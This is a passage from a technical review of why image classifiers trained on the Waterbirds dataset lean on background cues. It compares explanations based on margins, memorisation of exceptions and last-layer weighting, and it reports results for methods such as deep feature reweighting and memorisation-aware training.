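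Both measurements concern a linear layer on frozen features. In full fine-tuning, training can widen the margins by changing either the features or the last layer. Hill and colleagues' results therefore do not show how close a fully fine-tuned network comes to a maximum-margin solution. But they make it unsafe to assume that a theorem about the end point of training describes a network after a few hundred epochs.

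A weaker form of the view survives slow convergence. Puli and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on losses of this kind tends to follow the path of solutions found by gradually loosening a penalty on the weights. Strong features need smaller weights all along that path, so training can favour them long before it approaches the maximum margin. This form is hard to tell apart from the claim that networks learn strong signals first, because both predict that making the background weaker should help. They differ on how the network treats exceptions, such as gulls in forests, late in training. If the wide-margin view is right, the network fits them through details of the individual pictures, and longer training does not make it rely on the bird instead.

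## The view that memorising the exceptions removes the pressure to learn the bird

Only 240 training pictures in Waterbirds show a bird against a mismatched background, and a ResNet-50 has about 100,000 weights for each of them. It can therefore memorise these exceptions by relying on details that do not help with new pictures, such as a forked branch that appears only in one picture of a gull in a forest. On this view, memorisation keeps the network from learning to rely on the bird, because only the exceptions penalise use of the background, and their loss is close to zero once the network has memorised them.

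In the toy model of Puli and colleagues with 95% of examples matched, learning the shortcut reduces the pull on the core feature from 0.5 to 0.095. This weaker pull lasts as long as the model misclassifies the exceptions. If the model can memorise them through noise, they no longer limit the shortcut's growth. For example, the shortcut can grow until matched examples have a margin of 5, while noise lifts the exceptions to the same margin. The steepness of the loss is then about 0.007 on every example, which reduces the pull on the core feature from 0.095 to about 0.007.

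### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

The standard ERM run on Waterbirds fits this account. It reached near-perfect training accuracy in every group but 60% test accuracy in the worst one. Delzer and Bender report the same pattern in their reproducibility study, where networks often classified every minority training example correctly but did poorly on new ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for memorisation by blurring the training pictures. The blur spanned about a tenth of the picture's width, enough to remove fine detail but not colour and coarse structure. It changed the trained network's prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then used the changed predictions in place of group labels and retrained with balanced sampling. Worst-group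 accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

The blur test identifies exceptions well, but it is weaker evidence that the network memorised them. Blurring removes the shape of a gull's bill but leaves the forest recognisable, so a network that classified the gull by its bill would also change its answer. Running the same test on correctly classified test pictures from the minority groups would help distinguish memorisation from use of the bill, since the network cannot have memorised pictures it was not trained on. The results also come from a single training run.

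### Model size and the failure of reweighting

If memorisation is the problem, larger models should do worse on the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of overparameterisation, which means making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10, a small image classifier. On Waterbirds they passed features from a frozen ResNet-18 through random projections and fitted a linear classifier to the result. They made this model larger by adding projections rather than by fine-tuning larger networks.

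They trained these models on a reweighted loss that gives more weight to examples from the minority groups. On both datasets, models large enough to fit all the training data had lower average test error than smaller ones, but higher worst-group error.

Their explanation is that training favours small weights, and that memorising more examples requires larger weights. A large model therefore tends to learn the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. The background rule leaves the 240 exceptions to memorise, while a rule based on the bird leaves every picture in which the bird is hard to recognise, whatever the background. The table assumes, for illustration, that the bird rule fails on 10% of each group.

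| Training data | Left to memorise by background rule | Left to memorise by bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 pictures | 240 | 480 |
| All pictures, groups reweighted equally | 240 | 480 |
| 56 pictures from each group | 112 | 22 |

Reweighting changes how much each mistake counts in the loss but not how many pictures the model has to memorise. It works for a small model that cannot memorise, because the background rule then has a weighted error of 50% and the bird rule 10%. A large model can bring the weighted loss close to zero with either rule, and the background rule needs less memorisation. Subsampling, which discards majority pictures until the groups are equal, makes the bird rule the one that needs less. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger models then had lower worst-group error. They note a trade-off, because large models and large datasets both reduce average error,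 but combining them raised worst-group error.

Fazla and Hashemi provide more recent evidence that removing pictures helps. They scored the difficulty of the bird and the background separately, without group labels, and used the scores to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training set. A model trained with ordinary ERM on this subset had worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than one trained the same way on all the pictures.

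Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of their explanation for a linear model in which the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. If the majority is large enough and the spurious feature is informative enough relative to the core one, the maximum-margin classifier has high worst-group error with enough noise coordinates. Without noise coordinates, the reweighted model can have low worst-group error. The argument depends on an imperfect core feature, whereas Puli and colleagues' theorem assumes one that always predicts the label correctly.

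The study explains why reweighting fails in large models, but not why ERM fails. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues likewise note in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization* that the belief that overparameterisation hurts the worst group comes from work with labelled groups. A small ERM model also fails on gulls in forests, including those in its training set.

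### A linear model with and without noise

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare the same task when the model can memorise and when it can't. Their data resemble Puli and colleagues' toy model, with the shortcut scaled up by a factor of γ, and with d noise coordinates of standard deviation σ. The background, *a*, equals the label in a share ρ of training examples and in half of test examples.

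The first experiment used ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5. Without noise, the model learned the spurious feature first, but the remaining errors on exceptions then moved it towards the core feature, and it classified new exceptions well. With noise, the model also reached zero training loss but failed on new exceptions.

Their theorem covers linear models trained by ERM with a vanishing weight penalty, as the number of examples n grows and with ρ above 0.501. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases, but the results on new examples differ:

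- Without noise, the model relies only on the core feature, and its accuracy approaches 100%.
- With noise, the model predicts a for almost every new example, whatever its label, provided that d is much larger than log n and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of matched training examples.

The condition on d makes the noise vectors of different examples nearly perpendicular, and the condition on γ makes the shortcut faster to learn than anything else.

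Without noise, if the core feature contributes c to the margin and the shortcut contributes s on matched examples, an exception has a margin of c − s. A model that classifies the training exceptions correctly must therefore have c greater than s, so it also classifies new exceptions correctly. With noise, a model can classify the training exceptions correctly and still get new ones wrong, because a training exception's own noise can lift its margin above zero even if s is greater than c.

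Bayat and colleagues prove that s ends up greater by using Puli and colleagues' theorem on maximum-margin classifiers. The theorem requires stricter conditions on the numbers of exceptions and noise coordinates than Bayat and colleagues state. Some such conditions are necessary, since a linear model with 100 noise coordinates cannot fit thousands of exceptions one at a time. Because the proof relies on Puli and colleagues' theorem, the result with noise is not independent support for the memorisation view. What Bayat and colleagues add is the contrast with the noiseless case.

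Memorisation does not always remove the pressure to learn the general pattern. In another of Bayat and colleagues' examples, a model had to learn a curve from noisy measurements. When the example-specific features were very small, the model learned the curve and memorised only the leftover measurement error. When those features were ten times larger, the model relied on them and only partly learned the curve.

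### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), removes the advantage of using the background. For each training picture, it needs a prediction from a network that did not train on that picture. Such a network cannot have memorised the picture, so if it relies on the background, it will get many of the exceptions wrong. The predictions come from an earlier method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which trains two networks on random halves of the data and encourages both to use the shortcut. Each network predicts the labels for the other's half.

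MAT then calibrates these predictions against the true labels, so that a prediction that is right 95% of the time gets a probability of 95%. During training it adds the logarithm of each class's probability to the network's logit for that class:

loss = cross-entropy(logits + log(held-out probabilities), label)

Suppose the held-out predictions depend only on the background and are right 95% of the time. The score then gets a bonus of 2.94 for a water background and a penalty of 2.94 for a land background. A gull over the sea starts training with a margin of 2.94, where the loss has a steepness of 0.05, and a gull in a forest with −2.94, where the steepness is 0.95. The pull on the background's weight is

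0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

The network gains nothing from learning the background, because the shift already supplies all the information the background could add. But the pull on a perfect core feature of size 1 is still 0.095. After training, MAT drops the shift and uses the network's own logits.

The shift is fixed for each picture, so it matters less as margins grow. At wide margins, subtracting 2.94 from an exception's margin has almost the same effect on the loss as giving the picture 19 times the weight, and reweighting alone does not change the solution that separable linear models converge to. Bayat and colleagues show on 100 artificial points that a shift can change this solution, but the shift they used grew with the size of the model's weights. In their main experiments they also stopped training early, based on worst-group validation accuracy, and MAT may need this to work.

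On Waterbirds, MAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over ten runs. With group labels available for validation, ERM reached 72.6%. Group DRO, which also used the labels in training, reached 86.5%. Two other methods that did not use group labels in training did slightly better than MAT, at 90.5% and 90.4%, according to figures Bayat and colleagues took from the original papers. Group DRO with groups inferred by XRM also reached 88.1%, so much of MAT's gain could come from XRM finding the exceptions rather than from how MAT uses them.

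Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the network memorised each picture. Their memorisation score is the probability that the network labels a picture correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so without having trained on it. Retraining once for every picture would take too much computation, so they approximated the scores with TRAK. Under ERM, minority pictures had higher scores than majority ones. Under MAT, scores were lower overall and similar across the groups.

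This is more direct evidence than the blur test, but we would expect any rare kind of picture to score high. Removing one of 56 waterbirds on land takes away more information about its group than removing one of 3,498 landbirds on land, even if the network learns about both groups in the same way.

### Tracing memorisation to a few neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of a ResNet-50 that store the exceptions. Its "neurons" are channels, each of which scans a picture for one pattern. The paper ranks the channels by the size of their weights, and separately by how strongly the loss on a group responds to small changes in those weights. It then sets the top one, two or three channels to zero and measures how accuracy on the training pictures changes.

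With the second ranking, accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups but only up to 2.2 in the majority groups. Replacing the channels with small random values had similar effects, and adding noise to them generally had smaller effects. The table shows the results of zeroing the three channels with the largest weights.

| Group | Training accuracy before | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
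|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 10.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Zeroing these channels changes training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, or six of the 56 pictures, but hardly changes test accuracy. This is what memorisation would predict, and the channels seem to matter for particular training pictures. Landbirds on water do not show the same pattern, since their test accuracy changes slightly more than their training accuracy. They do show it when only the top channel is zeroed, which changes training accuracy by 4.9 points and test accuracy by 0.9.

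The starting accuracies are a bigger problem for the memorisation view. This network misclassified more than half of its training pictures of landbirds on water, so their loss had not vanished. Yet its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind was even lower, at 35.7%. Many minority pictures may also lie close to the decision boundary, where any damage to the network can change its prediction. That would make the minority groups more sensitive to damage than the majority groups, even without memorisation.

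You et al. then tried to counteract the effect. After 40 epochs of ERM, they repeatedly copied the network, set the top 0.01% of channels in the copy to zero, and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The procedure also replaced cross-entropy with squared error, and worst-group accuracy was only 71.3% when they used cross-entropy. Their comparison of pruning levels starts at 0.01%, so it does not show how much the same fine-tuning would achieve without pruning.

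### What starts the shortcut and what keeps it in place

Memorisation cannot explain why a model first comes to rely on the background in Waterbirds. After one epoch, a model trained with ERM already relies heavily on the background but still misclassifies most of the minority training pictures, so it has not yet memorised them. The strength of the background signal and the skew in the data are more likely causes of this early reliance.

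Preventing memorisation is not enough to remove the shortcut. The strong weight penalty in the 2019 experiments stopped ERM from fitting the exceptions, but worst-group test accuracy fell sharply. The exceptions put pressure on the network to use the bird, but this helps only if the network can recognise birds well enough. Otherwise, misclassifying the exceptions may give the lowest average loss. This problem does not arise in Bayat and colleagues' noiseless model because its core feature predicts the label perfectly.

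Puli and colleagues object that the shortcut also appears in linear models with fewer weights than training examples. This is evidence against blaming overparameterisation, but much weaker evidence against blaming memorisation. In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates, only about 100 examples were exceptions, and the model still fitted these using noise. A model only needs enough capacity to memorise the exceptions, which can take far fewer weights than there are training examples.

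The evidence that memorisation keeps the shortcut in place is strongest when training already gives the minority groups extra weight. The strong penalty that hurt ERM helped group DRO, and stopping after one epoch helped it too. Both results fit the idea that group DRO can correct the network only before it has memorised the exceptions.

The question is still open for plain ERM, but researchers could test it more directly with the script that generates Waterbirds. Before each epoch, they could paste a different random 5% of the birds onto the wrong background. The skew would stay the same, but the network would rarely see the same exception twice. If memorisation keeps the shortcut in place, worst-group accuracy should keep rising late in training, when an ordinary run has already fitted its exceptions. The comparison would also need a run with equally varied exceptions that stay fixed, because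 variety alone could help the network learn the birds.

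## The view that the bird is learned but the last layer underweights it

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the errors on Waterbirds come mainly from the weights of the last layer, not from the features for the bird. This explanation is easier to test than the other four because researchers can remove the background from a picture or refit the last layer and see whether the errors disappear.

### Birds on plain grey

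Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four versions of the training set. In three of them, the landscape behind the bird matched its label in 50%, 95% or 100% of pictures. They made the 50% version by replacing as few backgrounds as possible, and the 100% version by deleting the pictures that didn't match. In the fourth, every bird had a uniform grey background. They then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against grey.

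| Match in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey pictures only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With grey backgrounds there are only two groups, waterbirds and landbirds, so the last column gives the accuracy on the harder class. Across the first three rows, accuracy varies by more than 53 points on ordinary pictures but by only one point on pictures with grey backgrounds.

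The 100% row is the most surprising. A rule that used only the background would have classified every training picture correctly, so training did not penalise relying on it. The network still recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained only on grey pictures. This counts against any explanation in which a network needs exceptions to the background rule to have usable bird features. A new last layer on ImageNet features never fine-tuned on Waterbirds already reaches about 88%, so fine-tuning did not have to create the bird features from nothing.

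Removing a cue can itself mislead a network. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of pictures in which a handwritten 0 or 1 is the shortcut. If a black rectangle replaces the digit, a network may treat it as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Plain grey could similarly resemble water more than forest. But a strong bias towards one class would have lowered accuracy on the other, and accuracy on the harder class was still about 94%.

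### The network that never saw a landscape

The network trained only on grey pictures could not have learned any link between birds and landscapes. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of the network trained with a 95% match. So a low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network has learned a spurious correlation.

A likely reason is that unfamiliar landscapes disturb the features. Waves or bamboo stems may activate features that the network uses for plumage or bills, and a network trained on grey backgrounds has not learned to ignore them. The network trained with a 50% match saw landscapes during training, and it reached 91.9%.

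The same control gave a different result on the reversed task, where the label is the type of background. A network trained on landscapes without birds scored 91.8% in its worst group when tested on pictures with birds, close to the 93.2% of a network trained with a 50% match. Perhaps a bird disturbs the features less because it covers less of the picture.

Disturbance can't explain all the results in the table. The networks trained with 50%, 95% and 100% matches were all trained on both kinds of landscape, yet their accuracy fell steeply as the match increased. But the control makes it harder to tell how much of the failure at 95% comes from the correlation, because some of it could come from having too few training images of waterbirds on land.

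### Adding the bird to the background

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the logits of a network trained on the ordinary 95% version. They showed it each complete test picture, then the bird alone on grey and the background alone. The logits for the two parts added up to roughly the logit for the complete picture, a pattern they call logit additivity. The bird's logit correlated more strongly with the complete picture's logit than the background's did. The network was therefore using the bird a good deal, even though it made many mistakes in the minority groups.

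Because the bird's and background's contributions to the margin add, we can roughly estimate how much the background counts in each network. We assume that the bird's contribution follows a bell curve, that grey contributes nothing, that a mismatched background subtracts a fixed amount, and that the same class of bird is harder in both tests. For the network trained with a 95% match, an accuracy of 93.7% on grey means that the bird's average contribution is 1.53 standard deviations above zero. An accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary pictures means that the average margin there is only 0.64 standard deviations above zero. The background therefore subtracts 0.89 standard deviations, or about 58% of the bird's average contribution.

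The same calculation gives about 13% for the network trained with a 50% match and 119% for the one trained with a 100% match. The bird's part of the score is about equally reliable in all three networks, but the background's relative influence grows almost ninefold.

### Deep feature reweighting

If the bird features are good and only their weights are wrong, new weights should be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the remedy of Kirichenko and colleagues, works as follows on Waterbirds:

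1. Fine-tune the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and record the 2,048 features that the network computes for each validation picture.
3. Select a balanced subset of these pictures, with 133 per group.
4. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
5. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these features and the bird labels.
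6. Repeat the fit ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The new layer minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

average cross-entropy + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

This penalty, known as ℓ₁ regularisation, sets many weights to exactly zero. That helps because there are almost four times as many features as pictures. The researcher tunes only λ, fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refits on the whole set.

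Each class is now half on land and half on water, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. In Puli and colleagues' toy model, the initial gradient on the shortcut's weight would be zero.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps classify the matched pictures that dominate this average. Without the ℓ₁ penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

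Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the result and reported the accuracy on every group.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Moving waterbirds from water to land backgrounds lowered accuracy by 23.7 points with ERM and 2.5 points with DFR. For landbirds moved from land to water, the drop shrank from 13.1 points to 4.2. The retrained last layer gave zero weight to about 65% of the features.

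### Where the bird features come from

The DFR result would be weaker evidence that the network had already learned the bird if it had learned to recognise birds from the 532 validation pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by resetting more of the network and training it on the same pictures. Resetting the last layer or the last two layers gave 93.1%, and resetting the last block of layers gave 90.7%. Resetting the entire network gave 35.6%, so the balanced pictures are far too few to learn birds from scratch.

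The balanced pictures are enough, however, to adapt a network that starts from ImageNet. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on them alone reached 89.3%. DFR beats this simpler method by less than four points, which limits how much fine-tuning on the skewed training set can be credited for the bird features.

The features also vary much less in quality than the networks' ordinary scores suggest. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that had scored 24.1% reached 88.0%.

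In another experiment, they removed the minority groups from the first stage of training, and the network scored 31.9% on the worst group. They then fitted a new last layer on a balanced subset of the training set, which included minority examples the network had not been trained on, and worst-group accuracy rose to 89.9%. A network trained on all the groups reached 90.2% after the same refit, so including the 240 minority examples in the first stage made almost no difference.

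This experiment also shows one way memorisation does harm. When the network had trained on the exceptions, their features were distributed differently from those of new pictures in the same groups, so a last layer fitted to them learned from unrepresentative examples. The two distributions matched when the network had not seen the exceptions. For this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer to held-out pictures.

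### Comparing the features of ERM and group DRO

If ERM fails because of its last layer, a training method that does better might be improving only that layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. DFR refits each network's last layer on balanced data, so any remaining performance gap between the networks should reflect their features.

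On Waterbirds, ERM rose from 68.8% to 91.1% after DFR, while group DRO, with the checkpoint chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, fell from 90.6% to 90.0%. The gap of almost 22 points disappeared, and ERM's small final lead was within sampling error. Izmailov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to small groups or small classes in the loss. Across their image and text datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

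They also looked at many runs of group DRO. The final checkpoints often had low worst-group accuracy, which DFR raised considerably, but DFR did not improve the best checkpoints. This suggests that the best checkpoints already had nearly optimal last-layer weights, and that long training mostly damages those weights while leaving the bird features usable. The length of ERM training likewise had little effect on accuracy after DFR.

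The weight penalty followed a similar pattern. ERM networks trained on Waterbirds without a penalty had lower worst-group accuracy than those with a well-chosen one, but their accuracy after DFR was close to the best. Stopping early or penalising weights may therefore help on this dataset mainly by changing how the last layer combines the features.

Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, as Izmailov and colleagues warn, because ImageNet pretraining supplies much of what the task requires. Two methods could perform equally after DFR simply because neither changed the pretrained features much. Izmailov and colleagues' results on satellite photographs are more informative because these images look little like ImageNet pictures and fine-tuning clearly improved the features. ERM and group DRO were again close after DFR.

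### Group balance in the two stages

For a time, last-layer retraining seemed to work even without balanced groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out data balanced by class but not by group. On Waterbirds this gave 92.6%, against 81.9% for class-balanced ERM on the training and held-out pictures combined. Their own version of DFR, which requires group labels, gave 92.4%. They called the gain from holding out some data a "free lunch" because it required no extra pictures or labels, but they did not explain its cause.

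On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues used half of the published validation set for the refit. That set was built with each class split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so giving the two classes equal weight also gives all four groups equal weight. Their method was therefore in effect DFR.

Hill and colleagues, including two of the three original researchers, tested this explanation in December 2025. They varied the group ratio, which is the size of each class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group, from 0.05 (one exception for every 20 matched pictures) to 1. They set the ratio separately for the first stage and the refit, keeping the amount of data constant and the classes equal in size. On Waterbirds, they held out a fifth of the training set for the refit and compared the result with ERM on all of the data.

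Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the first-stage training set. When the held-out set was less balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy. Accuracy after retraining closely followed that of ERM at the same ratio, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. In a separate comparison with the dataset's natural proportions and no class balancing, retraining on held-out training images did not improve results on Waterbirds.

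Hill and colleagues apply the same explanation to automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 method that refits the last layer on skewed data but gives each picture a weight proportional to

exp(−γ × probability the network assigned to the correct label)

Suppose the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a typical gull over the sea and 0.05 for a typical gull in a forest. With γ = 3.3, the gull in the forest gets about 19 times the weight of the gull over the sea. This would almost exactly offset the imbalance when 95% of birds appear on a matching background, so the method balances the groups without using group labels.

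These results show that refitting the last layer on unseen pictures does not by itself correct a network. If those pictures are skewed, the new layer relies on the background again. The original layer's weights suited the objective that training minimised, the average loss on skewed data, so the layer was not simply badly trained.

The central claim about the features still holds, and the new results strengthen it in one respect. If features from a skewed first stage can support nearly the same accuracy as balanced training of the whole network, they must contain most of the information about the bird. The failure then occurs in the last layer, as this view holds, and the averaging view gives a reason for it. Kirichenko and colleagues' figures are consistent with both views. Refitting the last layer on balanced pictures from the training set accounted for about 15 points of DFR's 18-point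 gain, and switching to the larger set of held-out pictures added fewer than three.

According to Hill and colleagues, there is no substantial theory of why ERM learns the core feature alongside the spurious one, although all last-layer methods depend on it doing so. They also say that researchers do not know exactly how refitting on better-balanced data shifts weight from the spurious feature to the core one.

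### Information lost before the last layer

The last layer can use only the information that the earlier layers pass on, and Kirichenko and colleagues found a case in which they passed on little about the core feature. They repeated Shah and colleagues' test with digits above photographs of cars and trucks, using small networks without pretraining and digits that always matched the label. A new last layer then recognised the vehicles no better than the 61.4% scored by one fitted to a network trained on the digits alone. A perfect correlation did less damage when the core feature was simpler. On coloured digits with a 100% match between digit and colour, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%.

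Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to earlier layers of frozen networks to look for information lost by the last layer. They fitted each classifier on data from the new test conditions and chose the best layer on validation data. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the usual last-layer features by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on a version of CelebA with several spurious features. For vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

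Features from earlier layers could help even when the new classifier was trained only on the original, skewed data. On CelebA, using them raised accuracy by about 20 points over the last-layer features. DFR would not detect such a difference, because it measures only how well the last-layer features work with balanced data.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tried to recover lost information by extending DFR to all layers. They combined the features from every layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 into one list and fitted a linear classifier on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then fitted a final classifier to the features with the largest weights. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images.

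| Dataset | DFR, last layer | DFR, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% |

The gains on CelebA and HAM10000 are modest, and most of the selected features came from late layers. On Waterbirds, adding the extra layers lowered accuracy by almost two points. Those layers may have added nothing useful to the last layer's features, or the balanced set may have been too small for choosing well among so many features. Either way, the result is not evidence that lost information is a serious problem on Waterbirds.

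### Features that mix bird and background

Information about the bird can also reach the last layer mixed with information about the background, which makes the two hard to separate. In a ResNet, each feature begins as a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the picture. Global average pooling then replaces the map with its average. If a map responds to a gull's bill at one position and to waves at another, the average combines the two responses, and the last layer can only scale them together.

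A linear layer can sometimes undo the mixing by combining several features. Suppose one feature is b + g, where b comes from the bird and g from the background, and another is b + 0.5g. Doubling the second and subtracting the first leaves only b. But if both features also contain independent noise of the same size, the result has five times the noise variance of either one. With hundreds of mixed features and only 532 pictures, complete separation may add too much noise to be worthwhile.

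Additive logits don't rule out features that mix bird and background. Averaging a feature map sums its values over all positions, so a feature that responds to both can still produce a score that splits into a bird part and a background part.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the mixing on pictures that combine a digit (the spurious feature) with a photograph (the core feature). They replaced one part of a picture with the same part of another and recorded how much the network's output changed. If E_core is the change from replacing the photograph and E_spurious the change from replacing the digit, the core share is the average of

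E_core / (E_core + E_spurious)

The core share of the final prediction was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% for DFR, and 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation, so DFR closed a little less than half of the gap between ERM and that network. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised the share only to 85.7%. At single positions within a map, the response usually came almost entirely from one part of the picture, which suggests that much of the mixing happened during pooling. Chew and Wang therefore replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions, fitted together with the last layer on balanced data, and the core share rose to 95.2%.

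Le and colleagues found mixed features in networks trained on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Some of the features that DFR kept responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. However, accuracy on malignant lesions was higher with a patch (98.6%) than without one (85.8%), so these features do not show that the retrained layer treated the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Le and colleagues had to paste the patches onto malignant lesions, so the retrained layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

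On Waterbirds, mixing seems to matter less. Chew and Wang trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds without pretraining. Accuracy on the minority groups was 67.4% for ERM, 73.3% for DFR and 74.6% for their own method. The learned weighting added only 1.3 points over DFR, with a spread of 0.5 to 0.7 points over three runs. Group DRO, which trains every layer, reached 76.7%. When a network has to learn its bird features from Waterbirds alone, refitting the last layer may no longer match a method that also changes the features.

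## Does the shortcut come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet has features for birds and for scenes before it is fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Its later reliance on the background could have three origins. Fine-tuning could strengthen the background features at the expense of the bird features. Pretraining could leave the bird hard to separate from its habitat, and the fine-tuned network could inherit that problem. Or both kinds of feature could be usable from the start, and training on skewed data could give the background too much weight.

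Researchers can test whether the shortcut comes from pretraining or fine-tuning by freezing the pretrained features and fitting only a linear probe. The table shows the worst-group accuracy to expect if the shortcut came entirely from one or the other.

| Origin of the shortcut | Probe fitted on skewed pictures | Probe fitted on balanced pictures | Full fine-tuning on skewed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
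| Created by fine-tuning | High | High | Low |
| Inherited from pretraining | Low | Low | Low |
| Selected from usable features | Low | High | Low |

### Frozen features with a balanced last layer

Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR, which fits the last layer on a group-balanced set of pictures, to networks before and after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. One network was ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), a much larger version of ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

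| Network and pretraining data | Never fine-tuned on Waterbirds | Fine-tuned on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNext Large, ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |

For most of the networks they tried, fine-tuning improved the result little or not at all. They did not find the 94% surprising, because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are categories in ImageNet-22k. Because of results like these, they warned that Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning.

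These results show that the shortcut does not come entirely from pretraining in either network, since a linear layer can use the pretrained bird features without depending much on the background. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted classifiers to predict the background from the features. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds did not make the background consistently easier or harder to predict, so it does not seem to create the background features.

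### Frozen features with a skewed last layer

In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) trained a linear classifier on frozen features from MobileNetV3-small, a compact network pretrained on ImageNet. The training set was the ordinary skewed one, with the two classes given equal total weight. The classifier correctly labeled 97.3% of landbirds on land, but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. Fine-tuning cannot have caused this failure, because the features never changed.

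Equal class weights do not remove the link between bird and background, because 95% of the waterbirds are still on water however much weight they get. The balanced pictures that Izmailov and colleagues used have no such link, which probably explains part of the gap between 56.5% and 94%.

The networks also differ, and MobileNet's features are probably worse. In another of Mansouri's experiments, a last layer trained on frozen MobileNet features had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7% with ERM and 67.3% with group DRO, so changing the objective recovered about 12 points on the same features and pictures. Weaker features could explain much of the remaining 27-point gap to ConvNext, but so could the small number of examples. Group DRO was trained on only 56 waterbirds on land, while DFR usually uses 133.

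*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it fits two probes on the same frozen network, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. An ordinary ERM probe had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% and an average accuracy of 93.5%. A probe trained with the paper's own method, which does not need group labels for training, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% and an average of 88.3%.

The ordinary probe behaves almost like the background-only rule. A network can therefore show nearly the whole shortcut without fine-tuning, even though its features support a much better classifier. The figures resemble those of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch (6.7% and 93.8%). Short training or a strong weight penalty might explain part of the failure, and other CLIP probes do much better.

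### Pretraining data, size and architecture

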